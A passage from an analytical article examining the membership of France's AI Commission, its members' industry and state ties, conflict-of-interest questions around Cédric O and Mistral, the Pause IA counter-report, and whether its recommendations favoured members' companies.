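| Research and higher education | Philippe Aghion (economist), Anne Bouverot (chair of the ENS board), Alexandra Bensamoun (law professor), Isabelle Ryl (director of PRAIRIE, an AI research institute in Paris), Gaël Varoquaux (computer scientist) | 5 |
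| Public advisory body | Gilles Babinet (president of the Conseil national du numérique) | 1 |
| Trade union | Franca Salis-Madinier (national secretary of CFDT Cadres, the managers' branch of the CFDT) | 1 |
| Civil society | Martin Tisné (co-founder of the Open Government Partnership, which promotes transparent government) | 1 |
| Consultant | Cédric O (former junior minister for digital affairs) | 1 |
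| No post given | Luc Julia ("expert in generative AI") | 1 |

Several members belong in more than one row. Boujemaa also co-chaired the OECD's group of AI experts, and Bensamoun sat on the culture ministry's advisory council on copyright. Julia was chief scientist at the carmaker Renault. O had co-founded Mistral five months earlier, but Matignon's description of him omitted this.

Judging by job titles, five members therefore worked for companies, or seven if Julia and O are counted. That is between a third and just under half of the Commission, too few to outvote the others. But of the seven members whose jobs suggested technical knowledge of AI (Barral, Boujemaa, Julia, LeCun, Mensch, Ryl and Varoquaux), only Ryl and Varoquaux worked in public research, so the Commission depended heavily on company employees on technical questions.

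### Independence from the state

In its method chapter, the Commission made independence from the government and Parliament one of its four principles, alongside expertise, collegiality and consultation. It also stressed that the government had appointed the members in a personal capacity.

Members were appointed in a personal capacity, so Barral did not speak for Google, nor Salis-Madinier for her union, but a member appointed this way keeps the same employer, salary and shares. The organisations did not always respect the distinction. In *Commission de l'IA*, the CFDT's official response to the report, Mathieu (2024) wrote that the union had "participated in the work". He may also have meant a hearing, but the CFDT's most obvious part in the work was Salis-Madinier's seat.

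Some members also had close ties to the state. Babinet chaired a government advisory council, and Ryl ran an institute that depended on public research policy. The Prairie Institute's biography of O describes him as a founding member of Macron's movement, En Marche, treasurer of the 2017 presidential campaign and then an adviser to the president. These ties do not mean that the government dictated the report.

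When Matignon presented the members, it did not announce any duty to declare their interests. In its method chapter, the Commission described no such duty and no rule that members should stand aside when a subject affected their employer. Members may have made declarations in private, but the report does not disclose which of them owned shares in AI companies, or whether Mensch took part in discussions of public funding for companies like his.

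French law defines a conflict of interest as a situation in which a public interest meets another interest, public or private, in a way that could influence the independent and impartial exercise of a function, or appear to. Because appearance is enough, a person can have a conflict of interest without having acted on it. The HATVP, the authority that checks the interests and later jobs of public officials, set out this definition in its *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), where it applied it to a former minister. No authority seems to have ruled on whether the definition covered the Commission's members, but it is still a useful standard because much of the later dispute confused having an interest with having used it.

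### The Pause IA counter-report

The most detailed criticism of the Commission's composition came from Pause IA, a French group that campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Volunteers spent about 400 hours on the counter-report it published in 2024, which it had 14 experts review. Pause IA objected that industry had too many seats and that no member specialised in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. It also alleged that four members, LeCun, Mensch, O and Barral, had conflicts of interest.

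Matignon's list of members supports the complaint that the Commission lacked safety expertise. Matignon described nobody as a safety specialist, though Boujemaa's work on digital trust comes closest. This mattered because the Commission made judgements about safety. It wrote that today's AI systems would not lead to the end of humanity, "contrary to the horror scenarios put forward by some", and that open models added no significant risk. It gave two pages to the question of whether to prepare for an AI more intelligent than people. A specialist might have agreed with all these judgements, but would probably have made the other members defend them at greater length.

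The Commission did address the subject, however. Many safety researchers also support its proposals for evaluating AI systems and setting binding international standards, though these fall far short of the pause that Pause IA wants.

Pause IA also asked AI safety researchers whether the Commission had approached them, and none said yes. This is suggestive, particularly because the field was small in France, but the Commission heard some 600 people and Pause IA could ask only the researchers it knew. The group also could not see what happened in the plenaries, including who argued for which proposal and whether anyone left the room. Its allegations rest on the members' known jobs and shareholdings and on the contents of the final report. Pause IA also had a stake in the dispute, since a Commission more worried about catastrophic risk would have been more open to its campaign.

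Bouverot has defended the presence of industry by arguing that most innovation in AI comes from companies. This is a good reason to seek technical knowledge from them, since few people in French public research had trained a large language model in 2023, and Aghion told OPECST that leading French specialists, including LeCun, often went to work elsewhere. But the Commission could also have obtained that knowledge through hearings, as it did from many other companies. Unlike the companies it only heard, members spent months in discussion with one another and had a say in the final text. Bouverot's argument does not explain why the Commission needed to let executives and founders from Google, Meta and Mistral approve the recommendations without a published rule on conflicts of interest.

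### Cédric O, Mistral and the HATVP

O's case is the best documented of the four, because a former minister needs the HATVP's opinion on any paid work for a company in the three years after leaving office. He left the government on 20 May 2022, and the following month the HATVP allowed him to set up a consultancy, on several conditions.

He could not work for, advise or invest in a private company if, as a minister in the previous three years, he had supervised it, dealt with its contracts or given an opinion on decisions about it. Until 20 May 2025 he could not sell services to the ministries for the economy, finance, local government or digital affairs, or approach them on behalf of his business or its clients. For three years after they had stopped working together, he also had to avoid lobbying former colleagues still in government. The HATVP recommended "very particular" caution with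 digital companies and suggested that he consult it before investing in one.

This decision barred O from holding shares in companies he had dealt with as a minister. Pause IA wrongly presented it as a general ban on holding shares in technology companies. Mensch told a parliamentary inquiry that he and his partners had founded Mistral on 28 April 2023, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch* (2026). That was eleven months after O left the government, so he could not have supervised Mistral or advised on its contracts while in office. The HATVP had used the same reasoning about O's own consultancy, which did not exist when he was a minister. The HATVP's suggestion that he consult it before investing was only advice.

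The HATVP could be strict when a company had done business with O's ministry. Its *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022) barred him from joining the board of Atos, a large IT services group. The state had awarded Atos several subsidies in 2021 for quantum computing, 5G and cloud projects, and O's department had given opinions on those subsidies. The authority found a substantial risk of a criminal offence punishable by up to three years in prison and a €200,000 fine.

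O made another request to the HATVP on 10 October 2023, three weeks after Borne had installed the Commission, this time to join the board of Artefact, a consulting firm that specialises in data and AI. The HATVP agreed in its *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023), after he had certified that he had taken no relevant decision about the firm as a minister. It again barred him from approaching his former colleagues and departments in this work. Its opinion did not mention the Commission. The HATVP's task was to compare the new job with his past ministerial duties, and it had not been asked whether a director of an AI consultancy should be advising the government on AI.

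The restriction on lobbying raises a harder problem than the shares. Borne had been a minister alongside O, so the restriction barred him from approaching her on Mistral's behalf, but she had invited him to give advice. The HATVP's conditions applied to his private activity, and a seat on a public advisory body was not obviously part of that. But he was also advising Mistral on public affairs, which normally means dealing with governments. A conversation about AI policy in a Friday plenary could have served both roles, and none of the three decisions settles how to separate them.

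In June 2024 the HATVP confirmed that it had opened a file on O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). Opening a file does not mean that the HATVP has found against him. The outlet wrote that questions about his career since leaving the government had been growing for several months.

O gave his own account under oath on 13 May 2026, before a National Assembly inquiry into France's dependence on foreign digital technology. In the minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026), the inquiry's chair, Philippe Latombe, described him as a co-founder of Mistral who held his shares through his consultancy, Nopeunteo, and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. O did not dispute this. On those dates, he worked for Mistral during most of the Commission's six months. (Mensch, who testified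 a day earlier, named only Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix as his co-founders.)

Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy leading the questions, suggested that O's views on the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, had changed between his time as a minister and his time at Mistral. He replied that they had not changed "one iota" and offered to send her quotations. He said he had always thought Europe too afraid of innovation. He also said the parts of the Act he objected to, which regulate powerful models whatever their use, had entered the negotiations only in September 2023. He had already joined Mistral by then, and he joined the Commission that same month.

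If his quotations support his account, they weaken the suspicion that his involvement with Mistral changed his mind. The conflict of interest remains, because a person can sincerely hold an opinion and also profit from it. O also told the inquiry that he wanted stricter rules for AI products aimed at children, although his new company sells educational AI to parents. Nobody at the hearing asked him about his work on the Commission.

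### From the members' interests to the recommendations

If the companies had captured the Commission, its proposals should favour them. Mistral had the most to gain. The proposed investment fund, tax credit and joint European order for computing power would help a young French company with large training costs. The Commission also supported open models, which anyone can use and modify. This suited Mistral, since Mensch described releasing such models as a way to displace established competitors.

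The proposals were much less convenient for Google and Meta. The Commission complained that three American companies took 80% of the growth in French spending on cloud services, and Google is one of the three largest cloud providers. It wanted the EU to use competition law fully against dominant companies and to adapt the Digital Markets Act to AI. The Act already covered Google and Meta. The Commission also proposed that international companies investing in computing power offer 1% of that power to developing countries. The companies with seats on the Commission were rivals, and Mensch says he founded Mistral to prevent an oligopoly of the large American firms.

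The Commission's position on training data is weak evidence that its industry members had put their interests aside. It wanted developers of large models to disclose information about the material they had used so that authors and artists could enforce their rights, which would be a burden for Google, Meta and Mistral. But the AI Act was going to require this transparency anyway, and the Commission asked for the simplest possible way of applying it.

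The close fit between the proposals and Mistral's interests does not show that Mensch or O influenced them. The government had wanted French generative AI tools before it chose the members, and Aghion's economic arguments also supported more investment and more competition. A Commission without anyone from Mistral might well have proposed the same fund. Public researchers also stood to gain, yet few people would conclude that Ryl or Varoquaux had steered the report for their own benefit. Unlike company shareholders, however, researchers on public salaries do not own a share of the institutions that receive the money. Drafts, minutes or a record of who supported each proposal could show whether the company members changed the outcome, but the Commission included none of these in its report.

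The CFDT's reaction gives a rare view of how much influence a seat on the Commission gave. Mathieu welcomed the recommendations on social dialogue, training for all workers and the evaluation of algorithms, which were close to the union's own demands. But the day the report came out, he also called it "excessively optimistic" about employment and said it offered nothing to people in jobs that AI might automate. He asked for insurance to support them while they changed jobs, and insisted on strict democratic control over access to health data. The CFDT also wanted workers' representatives to join talks on how to share the gains from AI, and wanted the €25 billion in public investment to be conditional on respect for the public interest.
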